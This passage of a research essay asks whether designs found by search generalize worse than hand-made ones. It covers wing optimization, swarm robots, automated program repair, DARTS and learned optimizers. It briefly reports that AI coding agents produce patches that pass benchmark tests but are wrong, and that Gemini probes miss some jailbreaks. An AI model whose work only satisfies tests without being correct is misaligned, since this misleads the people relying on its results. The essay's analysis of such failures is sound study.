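Drela found that the optimizer had given the correct answer each time, and blamed the way he had posed the problem. The bumps are therefore specification exploitation. The aircraft needed low drag across a range of conditions, but the score measured drag at only a few of them. For the surface to be smooth, the number of scored conditions would have to grow roughly in proportion to the number of free parameters, because extra parameters let the optimizer shape finer details that help in only one condition. This rule is about smooth surfaces,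 but it suggests why Thompson's search could produce such a fragile circuit. The search had 1,800 bits to set and tested them on one chip at nearly constant temperature.

The comparison with the hand-designed wing is informative but not controlled. The search started from that wing's shape, which Drela had already improved by drawing on earlier designs, some of which engineers had checked in flight. He also used gradient descent rather than evolution. This probably matters little, since both kinds of search tend to reach the same best shape on aerodynamic problems, though evolution needs many more evaluations.

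A second example shows that a search can produce a better wing when its score covers enough conditions. Drela optimized a standard wing section for aircraft that fly near the speed of sound. When he scored the section at only one speed, the search reduced drag at that speed by 37% but increased it considerably at lower speeds. He then scored it at four speeds and considered the result an attractive improvement on the original, although small bumps remained.

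Engineers have known for decades that a wing optimized for one condition can perform poorly at others. Even so, *Comparison of Point Design and Range-Based Objectives for Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* (Poole, Allen and Rendall, 2018) reports that minimizing drag at a single fixed condition is still the most common way to set up the optimization. Designers can instead score each wing at speeds drawn at random from the range it might meet. A Purdue master's thesis, *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design*, tried this with a genetic algorithm. The resulting wing was no better at the original design condition but had at least 32% less drag at other conditions.

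### Highly optimized tolerance

In 1999, physicist Jean Carlson and control theorist John Doyle proposed a general explanation for this kind of fragility, which they called highly optimized tolerance. In their account, tuning a system to withstand expected disturbances makes it more vulnerable to unexpected ones. They expect this whether a designer or natural selection does the tuning.

For example, suppose a row of 100 trees has room for one firebreak. A spark hits one tree, and the fire burns every tree on that side of the break. If 80% of sparks land among the first 20 trees and the rest are spread evenly over the other 80, the best place for the break is after tree 20. The average loss is then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 trees, while a break in the middle would always lose 50. But if sparks start to land evenly along the row, the break in the middle loses fewer trees on average.

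| Where sparks land | Average loss, break after tree 20 | Average loss, break in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the first 20 trees | 32 | 50 |
| Evenly along the row | 68 | 50 |

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle modeled a forest on a 32-by-32 grid and measured its yield, the average share of the grid that still held trees after a fire. For a planned layout, they divided the forest with straight firebreaks and searched for the best number and positions. For a layout meant to resemble evolution, they started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always where it raised the expected yield most. Adding trees this way achieved yields above 0.9, much higher than a random forest can reach.

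Both methods produced small, well-separated groups of trees where sparks were likely and large groups where they were rare. If sparks begin to land evenly, large fires become common in these layouts, and if a single tree grows in a firebreak, fire can cross into the next group. A random forest has neither weakness, because its layout does not depend on where sparks land and it has no firebreaks. However, it loses many more trees in ordinary fires.

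This supports the idea that fragility comes from tuning, regardless of who or what does the tuning. But the comparison between design and evolution is weaker than it looks, because a computer search chose the positions of the planned firebreaks, and the stepwise method involved no population, random variation or inheritance. The model therefore compares two optimization methods, and contains nothing like a human designer who suspects that the spark forecast is wrong. Carlson and Doyle also say that the model does not realistically represent any specific system. They list the Ariane 5 crash as an example of fragility in complex software, but do not analyse it.

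Carlson and Doyle also argued that tuned systems produce failures whose sizes follow a power law, meaning that frequency falls as a fixed power of size. *Re-inventing Willis* points out that, in a general version of their model, they obtained this result only by assuming other power laws. This criticism does not affect the argument about fragility, because the same reversal occurs in the row of 100 trees without any power law.

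*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models how the immune system ages. In the model, immune cells that remember past infections gradually replace cells that could respond to new ones. The body becomes better at resisting common infections and worse at resisting rare ones, even though none of its parts is defective.

Carlson and Doyle suggest a familiar engineering remedy, which is to plant fewer trees than would give the highest yield. The extra gaps reduce the timber yield in ordinary years, but they can contain fires that the planners did not expect. A designer can leave such gaps because they generally suspect that the forecast is incomplete. An evolutionary search will usually fill them unless it is scored under conditions in which they help, or its author limits the number of trees.

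## Which generalizes better when both are given the same task?

Carlson and Doyle's forest model contained no human designer, and Drela's search started from the same wing its result was compared with. A fairer comparison would give people and a search the same specification, the same equipment and similar amounts of time, then test the results under conditions different from those in which they were developed. Researchers have come close to this in two fields. In swarm robotics, they had people and searches program the same robots in a simulator, then tested the programs on real robots. In program repair, they had people and searches fix the same kinds of bugs, then tested the patches on inputs that hadn't been used to make them.

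### Five tasks for twenty robots

A robot swarm has no central controller. Every robot runs the same program and responds only to what is near it. Swarms are hard to program because the specification describes what the group should achieve, while the program controls one robot.

Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, compared five ways to program a swarm of 20 e-pucks, which are two-wheeled robots about 7 centimetres wide:

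- EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns 24 sensor values into two wheel speeds. It starts with 100 random networks, keeps the best 20 in each generation and fills the other 80 places with mutated copies of them.
- Vanilla assembles a program from 12 modules that people wrote in advance. Six are behaviours, such as moving towards a light, and six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as being on a black floor. A program can have at most four behaviours, with up to four ways out of each. Vanilla samples random combinations and drops the ones that fall significantly behind as tests accumulate.
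- Chocolate uses the same modules but searches in rounds, sampling new combinations close to the survivors of the previous round, much as an evolutionary search does.
- Free human designers write whatever program they like.
- Restricted human designers assemble Vanilla's modules by hand, under the same limits.

The designers were five doctoral students with about two years' experience of swarm robotics. Each set one task, solved a second as a free designer and solved a third as a restricted one. They set the tasks before they knew which methods would take part. The designers had four hours per task, and the automatic methods had 200,000 simulated runs, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on a computing cluster. Nobody could test a program on the real robots during design or change it afterwards, so every method had one attempt at crossing the reality gap.

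The researchers ran 350 trials on real robots, in two rounds. The first round compared every method except Chocolate. The restricted humans came first and Vanilla second, and both did significantly better than the free humans and EvoStick. The second round tested Chocolate against the two leaders, and Chocolate won. The five methods never ran together, but the two rounds imply this arrangement:

| Maker | Free design | Limited to the 12 modules |
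|---|---|---|
| People | Behind all three restricted methods | Second |
| Search | Behind all three restricted methods (EvoStick) | First (Chocolate) and third (Vanilla) |

Restricting the design helped both people and searches. This surprised the students, who had expected to do better when free to follow their own ideas.

The first round also showed how much each method lost between the simulator and the real arena.

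| Task | Best on the real robots | Loss from simulation to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | Restricted humans and Vanilla | Severe for EvoStick, far milder for free humans, small for the other two |
| Spread out while staying connected | Restricted humans and EvoStick | Marked for Vanilla and free humans |
| Cover the arena but avoid black areas | All about equal | A few centimetres for every method |
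| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | Vanilla and both groups of humans | Severe for EvoStick, with major failures in 4 of 10 runs |
| Gather on a black spot near a light | Vanilla, narrowly | Worst for EvoStick, then free humans, milder for the other two |

The free humans' programs scored well in simulation but worse on the robots. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), who report the first round in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, conclude that manual design suffers from the reality gap about as much as automatic design does. That claim is too strong for EvoStick, which lost more than the free humans in both gathering tasks. But having a human write the program clearly doesn't prevent the loss. The students wrote a program, watched it in the simulator and revised it, so they too kept what scored well there.

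Several limitations make the ranking uncertain. Each method produced only one program per task, so a lucky or unlucky design could affect the result. All five students came from one research group, as Francesca and colleagues acknowledge. Each student worked as a free designer on the first day and as a restricted one on the second, so practice may explain part of the restricted humans' advantage. The losses on individual tasks are also unstable. The same Vanilla shelter program crossed the reality gap satisfactorily in the first round but showed a significant mismatch in the second. Between rounds, the researchers rebuilt the arena and updated the robots' software, and the batteries aged.

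The ban on real trials also deprived engineers of one of their main tools. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* describes a common alternative, semi-automatic design, in which a person reviews a search's results, changes its settings and runs it again. The experiment shows how well people predict reality from a simulator, which is only part of what engineers do.

### Evolved networks against a random walk

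EvoStick is a simple method, so its poor results might have reflected its own weaknesses. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine methods that evolve networks. Four used advanced algorithms that track which combinations of parameter changes tend to raise the score. Another four used NEAT, which evolves a network's layout as well as its parameters, and the ninth was EvoStick. For comparison, it also tested Chocolate and a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

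Each design method produced ten programs for each of five missions, such as carrying virtual food to a nest or passing through a gate in the right direction. As in the earlier study, each design process had 200,000 simulated runs, and the resulting programs then ran on 20 e-pucks. The simulator added random noise to the sensors and wheels and varied the starting positions, the standard precautions against the reality gap.

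In simulation, all nine methods did significantly better than the random walk and generally about as well as Chocolate. On the real robots, they did only marginally better than the random walk and significantly worse than Chocolate, and the differences among the nine disappeared. Chocolate's performance also fell, but by much less.

The real robots' failures were capability failures, and the robots' paths suggest the causes. Simulated robots slid along the walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck, probably because the simulator did not model friction accurately enough. Simulated robots were also identical, whereas real ones differ slightly in their sensors and motors, and the circles that some swarms drove in simulation became squashed and irregular with real robots.

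### Overfitting to a simulator

Hasselmann and colleagues explain the results as overfitting, which happens when a search adapts its result to accidental features of the conditions in which it scores candidates. Their account borrows an idea from statistics. When a method learns from a sample of data to predict some quantity, its average squared error is

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the distance between the truth and a method's average prediction over many possible samples. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, which usually lowers its bias but raises its variance, because it also fits patterns that exist only in its sample.

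In the swarm experiments, the simulator corresponds to the sample. A neural network can connect sensors to wheels in a vast number of ways, including some that work only if walls are slippery. Most of these ways can't be built from the 12 modules. Restricting the design to the modules adds bias, since the best program may need something they lack, but it reduces the risk that the result depends on the simulator's peculiarities.

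Selection can turn small errors into a large loss, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 1,000 candidate programs are equally good, but the simulated score of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The program with the highest simulated score will be overrated by about 32 points on average. If a restriction on the design cuts the standard deviation to 2 points, the winner will be overrated by only about 6.5. The simulated score of a program that wasn't selected by its score, such as the random walk, will be right on average.

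The random walk performed about the same in simulation and reality. The researchers take this as evidence that the simulator was reasonably faithful and that optimizing in it caused the loss. The evidence is suggestive, but a random walk is a weak test of the simulator because it ignores the light and the colour of the floor and turns away from whatever it meets. It may therefore rarely depend on the features that the simulator gets wrong.

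If freedom of design causes the loss, networks with more adjustable parameters should lose more. Some of the evolved networks had an extra layer, which gave them about 350 parameters instead of 50, yet they did no worse on the robots than the smaller networks. However, all nine methods ended so close to the random walk that the larger networks had little room to do worse.

The second difficulty is that the modules contain human knowledge. Every behaviour module except "stop" includes obstacle avoidance, so Chocolate's robots could already deal with the walls that trapped the evolved swarms. Chocolate may have done better because its design space was small, because people had designed sensible modules for it, or both.

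### Later tests of the explanation

If the simulator were simply too inaccurate, designing in a better one should reduce the loss. Ligot and Birattari (2022) tried this in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*. They had a second version of the simulator, with more noise in the wheels and light sensors and more failures to detect neighbouring robots. It predicted the real performance of existing evolved networks much more accurately than the original did, so it looked like the better model. They then used Chocolate and EvoStick to design new programs in each version, ten per method for each of two missions, and measured the loss as

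loss = (simulated score − real score) / simulated score.

| Method | Average loss, designed in the original simulator | Average loss, designed in the noisier simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |

Changing the method had a large effect, whereas changing the simulator made no clear difference. The noisier simulator had predicted the older networks better mainly because nobody had optimized them in it. This is good evidence for overfitting, but the two simulators were versions of the same software that differed only in noise, so one with accurate friction might still have helped.

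Ligot and Birattari also pooled 1,021 programs from seven earlier studies. For the evolved networks, the median squared relative error of the simulator's prediction was almost 26, which corresponds to a simulated score about six times the real one. For searches over modules it was 0.1, or an error of roughly 30%. For human designs it was 0.08, but that group includes the random walk and the restricted designers, so it doesn't show that people cross the reality gap unaided. For pairs of programs from the same study, scores in the simulator used to design them correctly predicted which would do better in reality only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

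The explanation also predicts that overfitted programs should fail when anything changes, including the robot. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2023) tests this by moving programs between e-pucks and Mercators, robots about three times as large with equivalent sensors. In simulation, EvoStick's programs did better than Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for, but after the switch they lost significantly more performance and did worse than Chocolate's. Real-world friction could not have caused this reversal, since it occurred in the simulator. With real robots, however, EvoStick unexpectedly did better on the Mercators than on the e-pucks, so the size of the reality gap depends on the robot as well as the method. The swarms had only three robots each, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

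Too much searching can make the result worse, which is another sign of overfitting. Swarm researchers call this effect overdesign, and *Complexity Measures* attributes it to the reality gap. Stopping a search early can therefore help, as it does in neural network training.

The effect of a small design space is harder to separate from that of human-written parts. In *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020) assembled the same modules into a different kind of program, a tree of conditions and actions. These programs crossed the reality gap about as well as Chocolate's and better than EvoStick's, so how the modules are combined seems to matter less than the modules themselves. But because people had written those modules, the result doesn't show whether the advantage came from the human-written parts or from the small design space.

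A more informative test would restrict the search to modules that another search had made. Ligot, Hasselmann and Birattari (2020) built a method that does this by evolving small neural networks once and then combining them for each mission. Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2023) extended the idea to whole repertoires of generated modules. If such programs lose as little performance as Chocolate's, the restriction explains most of Chocolate's advantage. If they lose as much as EvoStick's, the human design of the modules explains most of it. The pooled figures from the 1,021 programs can't settle this, because they combine the 2020 method with five others that use human-written modules.

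Evolved networks don't always fail in the real world. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes evolved controllers that worked on a swarm of small boats in open water. Researchers doing such work usually take precautions such as building the simulator from real sensor samples and adding a cautious amount of noise. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) calls the evolution of neural networks highly effective for a wide range of swarm behaviours, but notes that evolving the layout enlarges the search space. The poor results above come from one laboratory in Brussels, whose members also invented the competing modular methods. They published their data and videos, but results from an independent group using its own robots would be stronger evidence.

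### Robots that timed a signal

The same laboratory later ran a larger comparison with human designers. Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, used eight e-pucks that could use ultraviolet light to leave trails on the floor that faded in about 50 seconds. Ten people, from bachelor's students to postdoctoral researchers, assembled programs from a set of modules, with four hours for each of four missions. A search method called Habanero assembled programs from the same modules, and a version of EvoStick evolved neural networks.

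In three missions, the human designers' programs and Habanero's did equally well in simulation, but Habanero's did significantly better on the real robots. In one of these missions, the robots had to gather anywhere in the arena. The human designers had them lay trails continuously, which worked in simulation, but the real robots became trapped around local patches of their own trails and formed separate clusters. Here the human designers and Habanero worked under the same restriction, and the human designers' programs lost more performance on the real robots. The researchers could not tell which design choices caused the difference.

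In the fourth mission, a search found the wrong rule instead of just losing performance, which was rare in these experiments. The robots had to keep moving until a blue light came on, at a random moment between 70 and 90 seconds into a 180-second run, and then stand still. The evolved robots did not react properly to the light. They used their trails to push each other gradually outwards until they stopped against the walls, at about the time the light usually appeared.

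The score only slightly favoured the intended rule. A robot that ignores the light and always stops after 80 seconds is wrong for an average of 5 seconds per run, which is less than 3% of the time. Detecting the light and passing the message on takes a more complicated network. Habanero and the human designers had a module that detects colours but none that keeps time, so the intended rule was easy for them to build and the shortcut was awkward.

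A light that came on after 20 seconds, or never, would be a clear distinguishing test, but the researchers don't report one. The case resembles that of the networks that ate every other item. The evolved robots' fault already showed under the design conditions, where they scored significantly worse than the others, so it isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense.

### Patches that pass the tests

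In program repair, a set of tests replaces the simulator. A patch can pass every test and still be wrong, just as a swarm can succeed in simulation and fail in the arena. GenProg, the evolutionary repair system that once returned an empty list instead of a sorted one, had a much better reputation for fixing ordinary bugs. Its researchers reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

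In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined those patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the bugs. Many of the others produced the wrong output even on the tests, and passed because the test scripts checked only weak signs of success, such as whether the program had exited normally. The overwhelming majority of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. The researchers then built Kali, a repair system that can only delete functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

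Kali had a far smaller design space than GenProg, but most of its patches that passed the tests were also wrong. Restricting the design space helps only if it excludes bad designs and keeps good ones, and Kali could only delete code, which can't fix most bugs. The swarm modules worked well because people had chosen them to suit the robots and the kind of task.

Edward Smith and colleagues made a more direct comparison with people in the same year. They used small programs that students had written in an introductory course, with two independent sets of tests. GenProg and a related tool made patches using one set, and the researchers scored the patches on the other. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches were better when the tests used to make them covered more of the program. The novice programmers also overfitted,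 and the tools did no worse.

That result compares the tools with beginners on short exercises, so it provides little evidence about professional programmers. But it does show that people who work towards a set of tests can make the same mistake as a search.

AI coding agents, which use language models to edit software, now write many patches of this kind, and tests miss some of their errors too. In 2025, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu studied such patches on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. They found that 7.8% of the patches that counted as correct failed other tests written by the projects' own developers, and that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' solution. A difference isn't always an error, but they inspected the differing patches manually and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong.

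In March 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers also reject working code for poor style, and the agents could not revise their patches after feedback, so the share of patches that were actually wrong is smaller than the share rejected.

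### The maker or the design space?

The swarm experiments are the only ones here that vary both the maker, a person or a search, and how much freedom the maker has. They suggest that freedom affects the loss more. With the modules fixed, whether the person or the search did better depended on how good the search was. Without the modules, both did badly, although the humans lost less than EvoStick on several tasks. Their freedom was not equal, however, since people could write any program while EvoStick could only adjust a simple network.

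Coding agents complicate this conclusion. Their design space is enormous because they can make almost any change to a program, yet a far larger share of their passing patches is correct than the 2 in 55 that Qi and colleagues found for GenProg. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A language model has learned from a great deal of human code what repairs usually look like, and this steers it away from most of the bad patches that its design space allows. Knowledge of what a good solution looks like can therefore partly substitute for restricting the design space, whether that knowledge comes from an engineer, a set of modules or training.

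None of these studies can show whether people or evolutionary search are more likely to produce a system with the wrong goal. The swarm researchers scored how well robots performed, and the repair researchers checked whether patches were correct. To compare goals, researchers would have to give people and a search the same specification, leave the same proxy available to both, and test the results on cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. The blue-light mission comes close to such an experiment and would need only a few more runs with the light at unusual times.

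## Do network architectures and training algorithms found by search fail differently from hand-made ones?

The swarm and repair experiments compared finished programs. Machine learning researchers also use search before training, to find a neural network's architecture (the layout of its operations and connections) or the algorithm that will train it. An architecture has no goal, since networks with the same layout can classify birds or play CoinRun, depending on their parameters. Networks built on a bad architecture train poorly or lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, which are capability failures. An architecture can affect goals only indirectly, by making one goal easier to learn than another. Researchers have measured accuracy far more often than this indirect effect.

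### How neural architecture search works

People first define a search space, the set of layouts the search can build. For image networks, they often limit it to a small unit called a cell and stack copies of the cell to form the whole network. The search selects the operations that connect points inside the cell, such as a convolution, which computes new features from neighbouring pixels, or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged.

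The people who set up an architecture search also choose its method, which may be evolutionary. A search based on reinforcement learning trains a second system to propose layouts and rewards it based on how accurate the resulting networks are. A gradient-based search represents the choice of operations as numbers that it can adjust in small steps.

Training every candidate in full would usually take too much compute, so the search scores candidates with a stand-in that takes less. This may be a smaller network, a shorter training run, or one large network whose parameters all the candidates share. A search can overfit to the stand-in in the same way that it can overfit to the simulator in the swarm experiments.

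### How DARTS collapses into skip connections

DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, is a gradient-based method that costs about as much as training one network. Instead of choosing an operation for each connection, it runs all the candidate operations at once and mixes their outputs. Each operation *o* has an adjustable number α*ₒ*, which sets its share of the mixture:

share of *o* = exp(α*ₒ*) / (sum of exp(α) over all the candidates).

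If a connection offers a convolution and a skip connection, and both have an α value of 0, each operation has a share of 50%. Raising the skip connection's α value to 1 increases its share to 73%. DARTS alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary parameters on training images and adjusting the α values to reduce the error on separate validation images. It then keeps only the operations with the largest shares, and researchers train the resulting architecture from scratch.

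In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on four simplified search spaces. In three of them, DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere. The fourth included an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose it in five of eight places. The table gives the average test error over three runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The last column gives results for a version that stops the search early.

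| Operations offered | DARTS | DARTS with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations per connection | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| Convolution or skip connection | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| Convolution, skip connection or all zeros | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| Convolution or noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

The mixed network's validation error kept falling while the architectures got worse. Zela and colleagues also built a space of only 81 architectures and evaluated all of them beforehand. DARTS came close to the best one but began moving away from it after about 40 passes through the data. A random search with shared parameters ended with a better architecture than DARTS did.

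Zela and colleagues suspect that the final deletion is partly responsible. The validation error was low for a mixture such as 73% and 27%, but deletion changes the shares to 100% and 0%. If the loss (the error measure that training reduces) has curvature λ around its minimum, moving a distance *d* from the minimum raises the loss by about λ*d*²/2, so the same deletion raises it ten times as much when the curvature is ten times as high. The largest curvature grew during the search, and across 24 architectures in one space its correlation with test error was 0.867. The early-stopping version ends the search when this curvature rises by more than a third within about five passes.

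The search probably also favored skip connections because they are useful inside the mixture, where they carry a clear signal past convolutions that have not yet learned much. Engineers introduced skip connections, which compute nothing on their own, to bypass the layers that do the computation. Someone who knew this would be unlikely to build a cell almost entirely from skip connections, but the search selected operations only by validation error.

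Making the search network more like the final network does not necessarily help. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) reports a strong correlation between test error and the share of skip connections, and argues that the usual search network, with eight cells, is too shallow to decide where they belong. But when *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) tried a deeper search network, DARTS chose skip connections for up to 16 of 16 operations. An alternative score that did not use validation images led to a moderate number. A survey, *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), describes another repair, which puts some of the engineers' knowledge back into the search by randomly disabling skip connections, often at the start and less often later.

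The collapse in DARTS is specification exploitation, because the search lowers the error of the mixed network without finding a good architecture. DARTS uses gradient descent, so the failure is not specific to evolution. An evolutionary search that trains each candidate separately has no mixed network to exploit, although it can overfit to small networks and short training runs.

### Robustness to altered images

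Zela and colleagues note that several groups found DARTS no better than random search on some problems. So some of the accuracy of searched networks comes from the search space, which people defined. The evidence on robustness is harder to interpret.

Much of the research concerns adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared searched networks with hand-made ones that had no special training against such attacks, and concluded that robustness depends significantly on the network's layout. In 2023, Steffen Jung, Jovita Lukasik and Margret Keuper tested all 6,466 distinct networks in one search space on attacked images and on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. Networks with the same number of parameters ranged from 20% to 41% in average accuracy under attack. This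 is good evidence that layout matters, but the study did not compare hand-made networks with searched ones.

Later studies used adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. According to *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022), architectures from searches that also scored robustness usually do better under this training than hand-made architectures or those from ordinary searches. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) used a search that scored both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the resulting architecture was the most robust of those it tested. The paper disputes an earlier view that searched architectures fall behind hand-made ones on harder tasks.

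The important difference between the networks in these studies is whether anyone selected them for robustness. The hand-made networks in the 2022 comparison, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, are general-purpose image classifiers, and nobody asked human designers to meet the new robustness requirement. The studies also promote their own search methods. Their results support including robustness in the score but can't show whether a person or a search would meet that requirement better.

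### The search for Gemini's probes

More recently, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) applied both hand design and search to nearly the same problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They designed several probe architectures by hand and also ran AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the variations. The search started from an attention probe, an existing design, and evaluated about 2,500 candidates.

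The researchers trained the probes on short prompts but needed them to work on prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words). An attention probe averages evidence over the whole prompt, weighting each token in proportion to the exponential of its score. If one harmful token scores 8 points higher than all the others, it receives 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in a prompt of a million. An architecture that takes the highest value instead of an average avoids this dilution. The researchers designed one, and AlphaEvolve found similar ones on its own.

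The table compares the starting point, the hand-made probe the researchers selected for further work, and two results from the search. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Jailbreaks are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards.

| Probe | Overall test error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
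| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% |
| Selected hand-made probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% |
| Early search result | 2.87% | 7.79% | 42.28% |
| Final search result | 2.53% | 4.76% | 11.28% |

The final search result closed about half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible one, less than expected from the scores during the search. Kramár and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise, because some candidates scored well only because their random starting parameters were favourable. They reduced this noise by training each candidate several times.

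The search and the human designers tied overall. The selected hand-made probe beat the final search result 51% of the time when the researchers resampled the results. But the two had different weaknesses. The search's score left out jailbreaks, and its final result missed more known jailbreaks than the design it started from. On a second set, in which a language model had hidden attacks in stories, the search result missed 27.61% and the hand-made probe missed 42.46%. Omitting a condition from the score therefore had an unpredictable effect on performance in that condition.

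The search also used some long prompts of a kind used with the other probes only in the final test. The researchers doubt that this distorted the results much, because the searched architecture also did well on another model with different data. But there it only matched the attention probe, with a median score of about 0.983, where 1 is perfect. The test data in that comparison resembled the training data, so the search may have improved little besides the handling of long prompts.

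### A learned optimizer outside its training range

An optimizer is the part of a training algorithm that turns gradients, the slopes of the loss, into parameter changes. Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimizer, keeps a running average *m* of each parameter's gradient and a running average *v* of its square. It then changes the parameter by

step = learning rate × *m* / √*v*.

The ratio is 1 whether the gradient stays at 0.001 or at 1,000. The formula therefore keeps steps a reasonable size on networks its designers never saw, provided the user picks a suitable learning rate.

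Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, replaced the formula with small neural networks. They trained these networks on a wide variety of machine learning tasks, using about 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips. To improve VeLO, they randomly varied its parameters and measured the effect on the final loss, a method called evolution strategies. On 83 test tasks similar to the training tasks, VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate every time, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. It did worse outside its training range:

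| Condition | Training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Few models above 25 million parameters | Fell behind beyond about 500 million, and was unstable at 8 billion |
| Length of run | Up to 200,000 steps | Lost its advantage, and on one task gave a worse result than with fewer steps |
| Starting point | Random parameters | The loss jumped when VeLO took over a partly trained network |
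| Kind of task | No reinforcement learning | A simulated four-legged robot earned less reward than with Adam |

With one training method, the robot only learned to stand still.

An optimizer comes closer than an architecture to having a goal in the behavioural sense, because it lowers the loss on many different networks. But VeLO's failures were capability failures, in which training became unstable or stopped improving. Metz and colleagues traced one failure, on a language model with 100 million parameters, to internal values that grew without limit. They fixed it with weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero.

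VeLO also requires the user to specify in advance how many steps a run will last. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested VeLO on four tasks and found that this setting could decide whether it reached a target in time. On one task it succeeded only when the setting was three quarters of the available steps, and on another only when it was all of them. VeLO was not consistently better than hand-designed optimizers with default settings. *PyLO* (2025) reports better results. VeLO remained stable and competitive with Adam over 150,000 steps, while another learned optimizer, trained on shorter runs, diverged early. The two papers' results are compatible, since 150,000 steps is within VeLO's training range.

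Later researchers made learned optimizers more reliable by putting hand-designed parts back. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) divide each learned update by its typical size to remove differences of scale, much as Adam does, and let the user set the step size. They trained their optimizer for 4.5 hours on one GPU, using four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. It stayed stable when training a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times larger than the training tasks, and did better than AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

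In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) first trained the same design to imitate a hand-made optimizer, then gradually let it depart from it. They also restarted many practice runs from later points, where learned optimizers tend to fail. The resulting optimizer beat AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still the best at 1.3 billion. As with the swarm modules, the search generalized better when people limited what it had to find, though the researchers also changed how they trained the optimizers in these studies.

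### Lion, found by search and simplified by people

An optimizer found by search can also be a short program that people can read. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an evolutionary search that started from AdamW and inserted, deleted and altered lines of code. The search scored programs on tasks that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. In many runs, scores on the small tasks kept rising after performance on larger ones had begun to fall. Half of 50 runs reached this point early, and those that reached it later tended to produce better programs.

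Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks ten times larger, then tested the survivors on tasks a hundred times larger. They also simplified the winner by hand. It contained an inverse sine that made no difference to quality and a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program never used. Three other lines divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only its sign. Two more lines updated a stored average *v* using the gradient *g*. With rounded constants, they computed

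*m* = 0.1*g* + 0.9*v*, and then new *v* = −0.1*g* + 1.1*m*.

Substituting the first into the second gives 0.01*g* + 0.99*v*, an ordinary running average. The resulting optimizer, Lion, moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of 0.9*v* + 0.1*g*, and applies weight decay.

This simple form helps predict where Lion will do badly. Suppose a parameter's true gradient is 0.1, and the gradient from a single training example varies around it with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over 16 examples, the gradient has the wrong sign about 34% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% over 1,024 examples. Lion's running average reduces the noise, but Lion still takes a full-sized step when the sign is nearly random. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, give the same explanation for why sign-based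 optimizers are expected to perform poorly with small batches, and found that Lion benefited greatly from larger ones.

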